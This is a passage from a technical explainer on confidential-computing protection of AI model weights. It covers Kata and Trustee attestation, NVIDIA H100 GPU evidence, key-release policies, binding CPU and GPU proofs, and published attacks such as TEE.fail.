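Suppliers have not always published the values this requires. Red Hat's development ticket *Provide reference TEE measurements for the initrd to do remote attestation* records that its build system didn't calculate or publish them for its initrd. Red Hat marked the work as done for version 1.12. Another Red Hat ticket, *kata containers rpm*, proposes a separate GPU initrd for Intel TDX because Kata's scripts install Ubuntu packages. Such an image would have a different measurement even with the same driver version, so a model owner can't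 reuse NVIDIA's reference values for Red Hat's stack.

With the driver inside the guest, administrators can upgrade it one pod at a time, and pods on the same node can use different drivers. According to NVIDIA, one of its older configurations used an image tagged `535-snp` for the confidential runtime class and one tagged `525` for the non-confidential class. These numbers match NVIDIA driver branches, so a single node could apparently offer both.

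### The cost of a larger trusted system

Putting the driver in the guest VM adds a large amount of NVIDIA's code, including closed-source libraries, to the trusted system. The launch measurement can't show whether that code has a security flaw.

A driver flaw that container code can exploit does less damage here than on an ordinary node, because the attacker gets control of only one guest VM. That control could still expose secrets belonging to other containers in the pod.

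The larger concern is an attack from the host. The guest's driver has to process the unprotected headers and queue pointers in shared memory. A bug in that processing could let a hostile host break into the guest, though Gu and colleagues, who found the unprotected data, did not demonstrate this.

Monitoring also becomes harder. On ordinary nodes, NVIDIA's DCGM software collects data such as GPU temperature, memory use and errors for the whole machine. Its usual host installation can't do this on a confidential node because vfio-pci doesn't provide the data. The driver's error messages go to the guest's kernel log instead of the host's. If a GPU starts to fail, the administrator may see only a slow or crashed pod.

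During the 2023 preview, an administrator could open a shell in the guest with `kata-runtime exec` and check the GPU. In production, NVIDIA prohibits this access because it would also expose the model. The application can instead run `nvidia-smi` and send selected results to the customer's monitoring system. The parties have to agree on which results to send, since detailed usage data can reveal something about the workload. The customer also has to trust the model owner's code to report accurately, which is a problem if the two disagree about why the service is slow.

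## Checking the CPU and the GPU before secrets are released

Before Trustee releases the model key, a model owner wants proof that the CPU is protecting an approved guest image and that the attached device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware. The CPU and the GPU each sign their own evidence. Trustee checks both, and a policy determines whether the results are good enough to release the key.

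The model owner, or someone it trusts, has to run Trustee. If the customer's administrator ran it, they could rewrite the policy and read the stored keys. Red Hat's *Discover*, the opening chapter of its Trustee guide, calls for a separate Trustee cluster in a trusted environment. The bank in the earlier example would therefore have to allow a network connection from its data centre to a server the model owner controls.

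### What the CPU signs

Three fields of the CPU's attestation report matter to a Kata pod:

| Field | Who fills it in | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | The CPU, as the VM starts | A hash that covers the guest's firmware, kernel, command line and root filesystem |
| Host data | The host, before the VM starts | The hash of the init-data |
| Report data | Software in the guest, for each report | 64 bytes of the guest's choice |

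The init-data is a settings document that the host passes to the guest at boot. According to Confidential Containers' *Policies*, it carries the Kata agent's security policy. A hostile host can supply different init-data, perhaps with a policy that lets the administrator run commands in the container, but doing so changes the hash in the signed report.

The CPU signs the report data field without interpreting it. The guest uses this field to tie a fresh random number and a public key to the CPU's signature.

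### What the GPU signs

NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at boot from the Device Identity Key and measurements of its firmware. Different firmware produces a different attestation key. The GPU certifies the attestation key with the Device Identity Key.

The IBM and Ohio State team that examined the H100's encryption also traced its attestation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools and found a chain of five certificates:

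| Certificate | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Driver | NVIDIA's self-signed starting point for the chain |
| Model | Driver | Links the root to the provisioner |
| Provisioner | Driver | Signs the certificates of individual GPUs |
| Device Identity | GPU | Identifies one particular GPU |
| Attestation | GPU | Holds the public key for checking the GPU's reports |

A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate and a matching false chain, so the verifier replaces the supplied root with its own copy of NVIDIA's root.

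The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some part of its firmware or configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier uses these identifiers to find two reference files, called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), in which NVIDIA lists the acceptable hashes for that driver and that VBIOS. The full check works as follows:

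1. The verifier checks the signatures in the GPU's certificate chain and asks NVIDIA's online status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
2. It checks the report's signature with the key in the attestation certificate.
3. It reads the driver and VBIOS identifiers and downloads the two reference files.
4. It checks each file's signature and certificate chain.
5. It compares every measurement with the allowed values. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

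The GPU can measure its own firmware, including the GSP firmware that comes with the driver, but it can't inspect the driver code in the guest's memory. Only the CPU's evidence covers that code, so the driver's reference file doesn't replace the launch measurement.

Intel (2026) publishes a sample result from its attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, which sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking. For each Blackwell GPU, running driver 590.48.01, the sample lists a valid signature, a matching nonce, secure boot on, debugging disabled and matching measurements. The GPU's certificates last until 9999, but those used to sign the VBIOS and driver reference files expire in October and December 2027. A driver that passes today could therefore fail later unless NVIDIA renews the signature on its reference file.

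The documents are less clear on how the result proves that CC mode is on. Red Hat's *Configure* lists a claim about whether confidential computing features are enabled, but Intel's sample has no such field. The mode may be among the 64 measurements, since they cover configuration as well as firmware. But according to NVIDIA, its attestation software development kit (SDK) can also attest GPUs without confidential computing, so a passing result doesn't necessarily mean that CC mode is on.

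Model owners should test this check before relying on it, by setting CC mode to `off` on a test GPU and requesting the key. Kata's confidential configurations don't work with CC mode off, so the pod may fail before it requests anything. The test is therefore valid only if Trustee's log shows that Trustee received the GPU evidence and rejected it.

### From request to decrypted key

Trustee has three parts. The Key Broker Service (KBS) communicates with the guest, the Attestation Service checks evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service stores the approved measurements. Inside the guest, the Confidential Data Hub requests secrets and the attestation agent collects evidence.

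Suppose the model owner has stored the model key in Trustee under `llm/key/v1`. The *KBS Attestation Protocol*, the specification for the messages between guest and server, leads to this sequence:

1. The model server requests the key from the Confidential Data Hub.
2. The attestation agent contacts KBS and states which kind of CPU protection the guest has, such as `snp`.
3. KBS replies with a challenge, which contains a nonce (a random number for one-time use), and a session cookie.
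4. The agent creates a temporary key pair in the guest's protected memory. It hashes the nonce and the public key together and puts the result in the CPU report's data field.
5. The agent collects the CPU report and the GPU evidence and sends them to KBS, with the GPU evidence in a field for additional devices.
6. The Attestation Service compares the CPU evidence with the stored reference values. It checks the GPU evidence itself or forwards it to NVIDIA.
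7. KBS returns a signed token that contains the results.
8. The guest requests `llm/key/v1`, using the cookie or the token, and KBS applies the release policy.
9. If the policy allows the request, KBS encrypts the model key with a new symmetric key, encrypts that symmetric key with the guest's public key, and sends both.

A host that records the whole exchange can't decrypt the reply, because the private key never leaves the guest's memory. An old CPU report fails because it contains the wrong nonce. The host also can't replace the guest's public key with its own, because the hash would no longer match the one in the signed report. The protocol specifies this link for the CPU evidence, and the next section examines how strong the link is for the GPU evidence.

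These steps prove the guest's identity to KBS but not the reverse. The protocol uses HTTPS so that the guest can recognise the real KBS, but the deployment has to supply the guest with the server's public key. The example address in NVIDIA's draft instructions uses plain HTTP, so a hostile host could redirect the guest to its own KBS.

The false server couldn't obtain the model key, but it could send the guest false secrets. Red Hat's setup, for example, keeps the public key for checking container image signatures in Trustee, so a host that supplied its own key could get the guest to accept a malicious image. Model owners should use HTTPS and put the server's certificate in the init-data, where the CPU's report covers it.

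If evidence from many GPUs makes the token too long for an HTTP header, NVIDIA advises setting `verbose_token` to `false`. This presumably removes detail from the token, so anyone whose policy depends on individual claims should retest that policy.

### The policy that releases the key

Trustee applies two policies. The attestation policy compares the evidence with the reference values and gives each device a rating of `affirming`, `warning`, `contraindicated` or `none`. The resource policy then determines whether Trustee releases the requested secret, based on the ratings and the secret's name. Administrators write both policies in Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project.

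This resource policy requires an accepted CPU and an accepted GPU:

```rego
package policy
import rego.v1

default allow := false

cpu_ok if input.submods.cpu0["ear.status"] == "affirming"
gpu_ok if input.submods.gpu0["ear.status"] == "affirming"

allow if {
    cpu_ok
    gpu_ok
}
```

The policy refuses every request by default. The next two lines test the ratings of the CPU and the GPU, and the last rule allows a request only if both pass. The examples from Confidential Containers test `cpu0` but not a GPU. The name `gpu0` follows the same pattern, so anyone who adopts the policy should check that name against a token from their own deployment.

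With a policy that tests only the CPU, Trustee would release the key in every one of these cases:

| Device that the host attaches | CPU rating | GPU rating | CPU-only policy | CPU and GPU policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine GPU with approved firmware | Affirming | Affirming | Releases the key | Releases the key |
| No GPU | Affirming | Missing | Releases the key | Refuses |
| Device that imitates an NVIDIA GPU | Affirming | Missing or rejected | Releases the key | Refuses |
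| Genuine GPU with revoked firmware | Affirming | Rejected | Releases the key | Refuses |

The CPU can pass its check in all four cases because its launch measurement covers the guest's software but not the identity of the attached devices. In the third case, the serving code might send the decrypted weights to the imitation device.

A rule has a similar gap if it accepts a guest whenever every device listed in the token has passed. If the guest sends no GPU evidence, the token lists only the CPU and a passing CPU result satisfies the rule, so the policy has to explicitly require a passing GPU result.

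Confidential Containers' default resource policy is much weaker than the example. It allows every request unless the evidence comes from the sample attester, a test program that produces fake evidence. A guest VM with a modified driver would get the model key under this policy, as long as it ran on real confidential hardware. NVIDIA correctly describes the default as denying clients that have not presented valid TEE evidence, but readers could take this to mean that Trustee also checks for approved software.

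According to NVIDIA's draft page, the default attestation policies for its GPUs suit most cases, and users usually need to provide only reference values. That advice applies to the ratings, but a model owner still has to replace the resource policy, or Trustee will ignore a poor rating. Red Hat offers a Permissive profile for testing, which allows all requests, and a Restricted profile for production.

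In Red Hat's version, the file that holds the reference values starts empty. Red Hat's `veritas` tool calculates the CPU values from the type of processor protection and the init-data. If nobody fills the file, a policy that requires an `affirming` CPU should refuse every pod, and an administrator in a hurry might then relax the policy instead of adding the values.

A policy can check individual ratings in the token, which cover up to eight aspects of each device. A value of 2 for `executables` means the guest loaded only approved software during boot. A policy can also set different conditions for different secrets. For example, a model owner could release a registry password to any approved CPU guest but release the model key only to guests that also have an approved GPU.

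The resource policy can check the init-data as well. Model owners should confirm that one of their policies does so, because the hash protects the Kata agent's policy only if Trustee compares it with the expected value.

Confidential Containers' examples name the decision `allow` in some places and `allowed` in others, so it is worth testing each policy with one request that should succeed and several that should fail.

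### Sending GPU evidence to NVIDIA or checking it locally

NVIDIA runs an online verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Trustee uses it by default when installed the way NVIDIA recommends, and Red Hat configures it automatically. The guest sends its evidence to Trustee, which forwards the GPU part to NRAS, so the customer doesn't have to give the pod internet access.

A "local" GPU check may or may not need a connection to NVIDIA. According to Red Hat, in Trustee's local mode the operator enters the expected GPU hashes by hand and Trustee needs no connection to NVIDIA. Intel's optional local verifier does the comparison itself but still gets the reference files and certificate status from NVIDIA.

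| | NRAS | Intel's local verifier | Trustee's local mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference values | NVIDIA maintains them | The verifier downloads NVIDIA's files | The Trustee operator enters them |
| Data that NVIDIA receives | The full GPU evidence | Requests for reference files and certificate status | None |
| Revocation checks | NVIDIA checks during each attestation | The verifier asks NVIDIA | No live check with NVIDIA |
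| If NVIDIA's services fail | No GPU result | Depends on which files and responses the verifier can still get | No effect |

With NRAS, NVIDIA learns which individual GPU is being attested, when, and with which driver and VBIOS. Someone with all these records could estimate how often a company starts GPU pods and on how many cards. Trustee forwards only the GPU evidence, so NVIDIA doesn't receive the CPU evidence, the model key or any prompts. Intel's local verifier reveals less, but a status request for a GPU's identity certificate would still identify the individual card.

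The Kata Containers project considers the remote mode important for its architecture and notes that using it requires a licensing agreement with NVIDIA. Intel strongly recommends an NRAS API key for production, because NVIDIA doesn't guarantee the service's availability without one and may limit requests. Red Hat's sample configuration for Trustee has no entry for this key, so its users may want to ask how to supply one.

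An NRAS outage affects new pods first. Intel's service issues no token if NRAS is unavailable, even if the CPU evidence is valid. A long delay can also make the nonce expire. In Trustee, a policy that requires an accepted GPU should refuse the key in the same situation. Running pods continue because they already have the key, but if a server fails during the outage, the customer can't replace that server's pods until NRAS recovers. Spare pods that have already loaded the model reduce this risk, but they leave GPUs idle.

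NVIDIA recommends its own attestation service, NRAS, on security grounds. *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* says the service offers the highest level of security and simple operation, but doesn't compare it with a local verifier on a separate trusted server. The "Most Secure" label makes sense compared with the local check in the 2023 preview, which ran inside the guest and sent no results outside it. A well-maintained Trustee server in local mode avoids that weakness. Its disadvantage is maintenance, since the operator has to collect new hashes after each update and find another way to learn of revoked firmware.

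NRAS is the practical choice for most users of the current stack. Red Hat didn't support local mode in version 1.12 of OpenShift sandboxed containers, and NVIDIA discourages running its older Python verifier on its own in production. A site with no connection to NVIDIA would need local mode and should confirm that its supplier supports it.

### The Ready state

The Ready state setting lets a GPU in CC mode accept work. An administrator with access to the guest could turn it on by hand with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`.

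According to NVIDIA's early-access guide, Confidential Containers' attestation agent sets the GPU to Ready as part of remote attestation. The documentation for NVIDIA's SDK warns that a GPU doesn't become Ready automatically after attestation, and that the user or the control plane must make the change. These accounts can both be true, because the SDK only checks the GPU, while the agent in a Kata guest checks it and then sets the state.

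There are therefore two ways for a Kata pod's GPU to become Ready:

| Who sets the state | When | What has happened first |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation agent | During attestation | The agent has collected CPU and GPU evidence for Trustee |
| NVRC | During boot, if the kernel command line contains `nvrc.smi.srs=1` | No attestation |

Kata's guide doesn't specify whether the agent waits for Trustee's approval before it sets the Ready state. Either way, the Ready state is a poor substitute for a remote check, because the guest's own software controls it and a modified guest could set it immediately. Trustee protects the model owner by refusing to release the key to such a guest.

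### Why a working GPU pod may be unchecked

Attestation doesn't run just because an administrator has installed Trustee and given the guest its address. The address goes in a kernel option, `agent.aa_kbc_params`. According to Kata Containers, this option is necessary for attestation but doesn't start it. The guest begins the exchange only when it needs something from KBS, in one of these situations:

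- It has to download an encrypted container image.
- It needs a password for a private image registry.
- The pod uses a sealed secret.
- The application requests a secret directly.

A model owner can force an attestation before any container starts by setting `agent.image_registry_auth` on the command line to the location of a password in KBS. The guest then requests that password at boot, even if the pod's image is public.

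If a pod sets only the KBS address, it boots, the driver finds the GPU and Kubernetes may show the pod as running. But the GPU isn't Ready, so CUDA programs can't use it. Adding `nvrc.smi.srs=1` makes the GPU usable, but a user who finds the option while troubleshooting may not realise that it works by skipping the check.

Kata's version of the vector-addition sample includes the option as an annotation:

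```yaml
metadata:
  annotations:
    io.katacontainers.config.hypervisor.kernel_params: "nvrc.smi.srs=1"
```

With this annotation, the pod runs and prints "Test PASSED". This shows that passthrough, the guest's driver and CUDA all work, but not that anyone attested the GPU. Kata's own test of this sample doesn't require a KBS.

NVIDIA's Trustee quickstart runs on an ordinary Linux machine with no GPU, and its test client always sends fake evidence. The expected result is a refusal, which confirms only that the services are running. The quickstart also downloads the latest Trustee images by default, even if the user has selected version 0.21.0. NVIDIA provides exact image identifiers for users who want a fixed version, which is sensible for software that controls the release of keys.

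Red Hat provides a fuller test. Its sample pod runs the same kind of CUDA program, and the administrator then requests a stored secret named `attestation-status` from inside the container, which triggers CPU and GPU attestation. The reply, `success`, is only the text that the administrator stored earlier, and under the Permissive profile Trustee would release it without a strict check. Trustee's log is better evidence, since it should show that NRAS verified the GPU and that the policy then allowed the release.

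In this test, the pod's `Running` status doesn't show that the CUDA program succeeded, because the script continues even if the program fails. The administrator also has to run a command inside the container, which a production agent policy should forbid. In production, the application can make the same request itself.

### Whether the CPU measurement reveals the option

A customer's administrator could add `nvrc.smi.srs=1` to a pod without telling the model owner. Kata's guide doesn't state whether the CPU's evidence would reveal this, but it probably would, because the annotation adds the option to the kernel command line, which the CPU's measurements cover in the setup described earlier. To detect the option on Intel processors, the attestation policy has to compare the registers for the later boot steps as well as the one for the firmware.

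The change helps only if Trustee compares the measurement with the right reference value. Under the default resource policy, the change has no effect. A model owner who calculated the reference value from a working copy of the vector-addition pod would also have approved the option by accident. To confirm that the comparison works, the model owner can start the pod with and without the option and check that Trustee accepts only the intended version.

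Even an undetected `nvrc.smi.srs=1` doesn't release the model key. The guest still has to request the key, and a policy that requires an accepted GPU still applies. The greater risk is to data that the pod can process without requesting a secret. Suppose a company uses a rented cloud server to run an open-weight model on private records. If the pod never requests a secret from KBS, it can process those records on an unchecked GPU. The company should make the pod fetch a secret before it accepts any records, even if there is no model key to protect.

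### Session keys exist before attestation

On the H100, the driver and the GPU establish their session keys before attestation, so any claim that the GPU releases them only after attestation succeeds is wrong. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU agree on their shared secret before the GSP's main firmware starts. The attestation tools fetch the GPU's report later, through the driver.

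The vector-addition sample points to the same conclusion. It runs without attestation on a GPU in CC mode, yet its data crosses the PCIe bus through the encrypted channels described earlier, so the keys must already exist. The switch to the Ready state is the step that can wait for attestation, and Gu and colleagues write that the user decides whether to make it after the verifier reports its result.

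The guest may therefore have agreed on keys with a device that nobody has checked. The later attestation protects the weights only if the GPU that signs the report also holds the session keys.

### After the pod has started

After a successful attestation, the guest can use its session cookie to request more secrets without sending new evidence. The token serves the same purpose over longer periods. KBS may then rely on an outdated result, but shorter cookie and token lifetimes lead to a new check sooner.

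NVIDIA and Kata Containers describe attestation only as a response to a request for a secret, not as a regular check on running pods. A model owner who wants regular checks has to build them into the serving code. For example, the server could request a small secret every day, after the previous session has expired, and stop accepting prompts if Trustee refuses. KBS would send a new challenge each time, and the guest would create a new key pair and collect new evidence.

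A repeated check would rarely find that the pod itself had changed. The CPU fixes the launch measurement when the VM starts, so an attacker who broke into the guest later wouldn't alter it. The GPU's firmware normally changes only with a reset, which also destroys the session keys. Repeating the check is more useful for catching changes in what NVIDIA or the model owner considers safe.

For instance, NVIDIA might discover a serious flaw in a VBIOS version and revoke the certificate for its reference file. The status check would then fail for every GPU with that version. Pods that had already received their keys would keep running, but a replacement pod on the same server would get no key until the administrator installed a newer VBIOS. If the flaw were in the driver instead, the customer would need a new guest image, and the model owner would have to approve its launch measurement.

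NRAS makes this response fast, but a decision by NVIDIA can then stop a customer's new pods even if the customer has changed nothing. In Trustee's local mode, the old hashes keep working until the Trustee operator removes them.

Trustee can't take back a key that a guest already holds. If the serving code doesn't stop on its own, the model owner has to ask the customer to delete the pod, and the customer may be the party the owner is guarding against. The owner can limit the damage by encrypting each new version of the model with a new key, so a pod that no longer passes attestation can't load later versions.

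## Whether both proofs come from the same machine

Trustee can accept reports from a CPU and a GPU that are in different machines. Suppose an administrator starts a guest VM on one server and keeps a genuine H100 in another. The CPU signs a valid report about the guest, and the H100 signs a valid report about itself. If Trustee receives both reports in one request, both pass, even though the guest has no connection to that H100.

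For the weights to be safe, the chips can be in different cases, but the guest's encrypted session has to end in the GPU that signed the report. Any device between the guest and that GPU can then read only ciphertext. If the session ends in some other device, the report describes a GPU that will never hold the weights. The GPU's report alone isn't enough to confirm where the session ends, because it describes the card, its firmware and its configuration, not the VM using the card.

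### The argument from the guest's software

The usual answer relies on the software inside the guest:

1. The CPU's report contains the launch measurement. If it matches the approved value, the guest started with the approved driver and attestation agent.
2. That driver opened the encrypted session with the attached GPU and holds the session keys.
3. The agent collects the GPU's evidence through the same driver, so the evidence comes from the GPU at the other end of the session.
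4. KBS sent a fresh nonce, which rules out reports that someone recorded earlier.
5. KBS encrypts the model key for a public key that the CPU's report covers, so only this guest can decrypt it.

If every step holds, the guest that receives the model key is also the guest with a session to the attested GPU.

The third step depends on the driver checking the GPU's certificate and signature during the SPDM key exchange. Without that check, a hostile host could attach a fake device that runs its own session with the driver and forwards only the evidence request to a genuine GPU. Trustee receives the GPU's report but not the key exchange, so it has to rely on the measured driver for the check.

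The host can also swap one genuine GPU for another before the guest starts. The replacement passes if its firmware is approved, and the weights are as safe there as on the original card. A model owner who wants a particular card can check for its unique identifier, which Intel's sample results include for each GPU.

### The premise behind the argument

Everything in this argument except the GPU's own signature depends on the CPU's report. *C8s* (2026), which describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, calls the CPU the trust anchor for attestation when a GPU runs in CC mode. Intel likewise writes that a GPU's trust model relies on the CPU's TEE.

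An attacker who can forge CPU reports doesn't need a confidential VM. An ordinary program can present a forged CPU report for an approved guest, forward the nonce to a genuine GPU on another machine and return that GPU's report. KBS then encrypts the model key with the attacker's public key, so the attacker can decrypt it. Checking the GPU's signature more carefully wouldn't help, because the signature is valid.

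A weak release policy allows a similar attack without any forgery. If the policy requires an approved GPU but not an approved launch measurement, the administrator could start a modified guest that fetches its GPU evidence from another server.

### Ways to link the evidence

Several designs link the two sets of evidence more explicitly. This table compares how they handle a host that replaces the GPU evidence on its way to the verifier, and an attacker who forges the CPU report:

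| Design | Replaced GPU evidence | Forged CPU report |
|---|---|---|
| Same challenge in both reports | Undetected if the other GPU signs the same challenge | Undetected |
| Hash of the GPU report inside the CPU's report | Detected | Undetected, because the forger can include any hash |
| One token with both results | Depends on what the CPU's report covers | Undetected |
| A field stating that the parts belong together | Depends on how the verifier fills in the field | Depends on how the verifier fills in the field |

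A shared challenge proves that both chips answered the same request, but not that they are connected, because a GPU will sign a challenge forwarded from another machine.

**A hash inside the CPU's report** is stronger, because the approved guest then attests to one particular GPU report. Manifold Labs does this in a service that rents out anonymous providers' GPUs. According to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), each VM collects a new NVIDIA report about every 72 minutes and embeds it in the user data field of a TDX quote, Intel's signed CPU report. That field holds only 64 bytes, so the quote presumably contains a hash of the GPU report.

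Manifold's boot sequence is less strict. Its key service checks only the TDX measurements before releasing the key to the VM's encrypted disk. The GPU check comes later and determines whether the machine may receive work. This order suits a rental service, where customers' data arrives after both checks. If a model owner copied the boot sequence and put the weights on that disk, the VM could decrypt them before the GPU had been checked.

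*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that also includes the GPU's attestation token in the data that TDX signs. The system proves facts about how a model was trained or used, and its prototype runs on TDX with an H100. The researchers confirmed the protocol's guarantees with Tamarin, a tool that searches for flaws in formal models of security protocols. Their threat model excludes tapping the memory bus and physically swapping GPUs, so the proof assumes, but can't show, that CPU reports are sound.

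**Intel Trust Authority's combined token** gives a model owner one signed document to check for both the CPU and the GPU. Intel's client collects the two sets of evidence separately, and Intel embeds NVIDIA's signed GPU result in its own token. Intel's signature establishes only that both sets of evidence passed, so the token doesn't by itself show that the GPU is attached to the guest. Intel's description of the architecture allows the GPU to be on a remote server, provided that the GPU's driver runs there too.

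**An explicit claim that the parts belong together** appears in a working draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for the combined results of TDX and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft Azure. The engineers submitted it to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, and updated it in July 2026.

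The draft includes an optional field, `ear_all_submods_bound`, which a verifier sets to `true`, `false` or `unknown` to report whether all the components are provably bound to each other. A model owner needs to know this, but the draft doesn't specify how a verifier should establish it. The sample token in the May version from Kostal and colleagues sets the field to `true` without explaining why. A cautious policy would refuse the key if the field is missing or `unknown`, but whoever writes the policy would still need to know what the verifier had checked.

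The draft also assumes that the VM's hardware stays the same after launch, so the platform must block anyone from adding a GPU later. Kata's NVIDIA configurations fit this assumption because they attach GPUs only at launch. Another field records the purpose of the GPU's result. A GPU can also answer requests from the data centre's management systems, and this field lets a model owner reject a result meant for those systems.

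*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) takes a different approach, intended for companies that operate servers. A security component on the server signs one token that contains a nonce and a hash of each device's evidence. The verifier compares the devices' identities with a trusted list of what belongs in that server. This can expose a GPU from another machine if whoever wrote the list is trustworthy. According to the draft, however, the method doesn't prove a device's physical location or prevent relaying on the bus, and attestation for tenants is out of scope.

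These proposals don't yet amount to an agreed method. In February 2026, Arm engineer Deshpande still listed binding separate CPU and GPU evidence among the open problems in *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing (CC) Workloads*.

### What Trustee's protocol links

Trustee's written protocol, the *KBS Attestation Protocol*, requires the hash in the CPU's report to cover the nonce and the guest's public key, but doesn't require it to cover the GPU evidence.

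The protocol leaves the attestation agent and the server to agree on how to combine evidence from several devices. An implementation could include the GPU report in the hash the CPU signs, or give the GPU a challenge that depends on the guest's public key. The protocol requires neither, so a model owner should confirm what their version of Trustee does before assuming that the CPU has signed anything about the GPU.

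They can test whether Trustee links the two proofs by using two servers they control. One server supplies CPU evidence and the other supplies GPU evidence for the same nonce, and a modified test client submits them together. If Trustee accepts both, it isn't linking them. The policy has to approve the test client's guest image for the test, or Trustee will refuse the request for an unrelated reason.

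The missing requirement matters less if the guest uses HTTPS and knows the server's certificate, because the host then can't change the evidence on its way to KBS. With plain HTTP, the host could read the nonce, get a report from a GPU elsewhere and insert it into an approved guest's request. KBS would still encrypt the model key for that guest, but it would have checked the wrong GPU. Protecting the weights would then depend on the guest's driver refusing to work with the GPU actually attached.

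NVIDIA's documents don't add another link between the two proofs. NVIDIA's configuration template calls for a policy that checks the CPU platform and the GPU's reference values, but its key-release entry doesn't require both to come from the same machine. In September 2025, Trustee developer Feldman-Fitzthum (2025) wrote in *Attesting Confidential Devices and Provisioning Secure Workload Identities with Trustee* that the support for devices such as the H100 was a first iteration.

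### TEE.fail and forged CPU reports

In October 2025, researchers, including some at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could forge its CPU reports. The researchers observed traffic between the processor and its DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work and cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup.

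The memory traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same location always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used the resulting patterns to recover an Intel attestation key. The machine was fully up to date by Intel's checks, so a verifier had no reason to distrust it. With that key, the researchers could sign any TDX report on any computer, without running a confidential VM.

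The researchers then examined dstack, software from Phala Network that runs containers inside TDX. After forging the CPU attestation, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which didn't require breaking the GPU or stealing its keys. Two applications, a Jupyter notebook host and a front end to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

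The argument from the guest's software can't rule out this failure. The researchers tested dstack, not Kata, but Trustee would face the same problem because it also relies on the CPU's report to establish that an approved guest collected the GPU evidence. Adding a hash of the GPU report wouldn't have helped, since the researchers could have put the right hash in their forged report.

On an AMD Zen 5 EPYC processor, the team extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL encryption library while it ran inside a confidential VM. Their summary doesn't report extracting AMD's attestation key, so they haven't shown that an attacker can forge SEV-SNP reports in the same way. The model key could still be exposed, because the guest keeps it in memory too, like the OpenSSL keys.

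NVIDIA's validated Intel hosts are among the affected systems. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, which include Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. A software update is unlikely to fix current Intel processors, because Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption through microcode.

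### Why the vendors' reply fails on the customer's premises

The vendors' reply is reasonable for a rented cloud server, because a provider caught tampering with its own hardware could lose far more business than one tenant's data is worth.

On a customer's own premises, the same reply excludes the party the model owner is trying to guard against. The bank's management may have no wish to steal a model, but a single employee with access to the hardware could do it. A company could also buy a licence mainly to get a valuable model into a building it controls. The equipment costs less than $1,000, which would deter neither the employee nor the company.

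The same problem is more serious for Manifold Labs. Patidar and colleagues assume that a hostile provider has full physical control of the machine but can't forge attestation signatures. TEE.fail shows that a provider with that control can forge them on affected processors. Manifold's providers are anonymous and take part for payment, so the service can't rely on contracts or reputation as a model owner dealing with a bank can.

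Attestation alone therefore isn't enough to protect a valuable model's weights from a customer with unsupervised access to the server. It still stops administrators who attack only through software, and it forces anyone else to tamper with hardware. To guard against tampering, the model owner needs physical controls that the customer can't quietly bypass, such as sealed servers with regular inspections. Otherwise, the owner has to accept the risk and rely on a contract.

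### Proving where a machine is

One response to TEE.fail is to release secrets only to machines in places where nobody can tamper with them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove that a machine is in such a place. It combines the CPU's report with a signed report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a physical or virtual security chip that records what a computer loads as it starts. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, so the TPM's signature connects the machine to that provider.

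An attacker could try to combine a TPM report from a real data centre with a CPU report from a machine at home. To prevent this, the protocol compares measurements of the same VM that appear in both reports. The prototype runs on Google Cloud's bare-metal servers with TDX. The protocol doesn't carry over directly to AMD, because SEV-SNP measures the guest only at launch and lacks the additional registers that the comparison needs.

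This proof covers only the CPU, so a model owner would still need the argument based on the guest's software to link the GPU to the CPU. But the proof would make that argument's premise more credible by showing that the CPU is somewhere an attacker would struggle to reach its memory.

The method suits on-premises use poorly because it relies on the data-centre operator as an independent third party. If the bank runs the data centre, the certificate is only the bank's own assurance. The model owner could insist on a data centre run by someone else, but in the earlier example the bank's records aren't allowed to leave its own.

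Chuang and colleagues also suggest releasing secrets only to specific CPUs known to be in secure places. TDX reports can support this because they include an identifier for the physical platform. A model owner could record the CPU and GPU identifiers before shipping a server and require both in the release policy. Evidence from an unlisted GPU would then fail. The list wouldn't help if the customer extracted the attestation key from the listed server, because the customer would also have the listed GPU.

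Network addresses are weaker evidence of location. Manifold's key service ties each VM to the internet address from which it first passed attestation, and refuses requests from any other address. This makes it harder to copy an encrypted VM to another site. But the service can't distinguish two machines in the same building that share an address, and the provider controls that network.

### What trusted I/O would add

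Trusted I/O would strengthen the connection between the guest and the GPU. Currently, the CPU's hardware and firmware take no part in the GPU session, so the verifier has to trust NVIDIA's driver to connect to the right device. Under TDISP, trusted firmware or software on the CPU side would also authenticate the GPU. An imitation device would then need a genuine GPU's private key to join the encrypted link, even if the driver's check had a bug.

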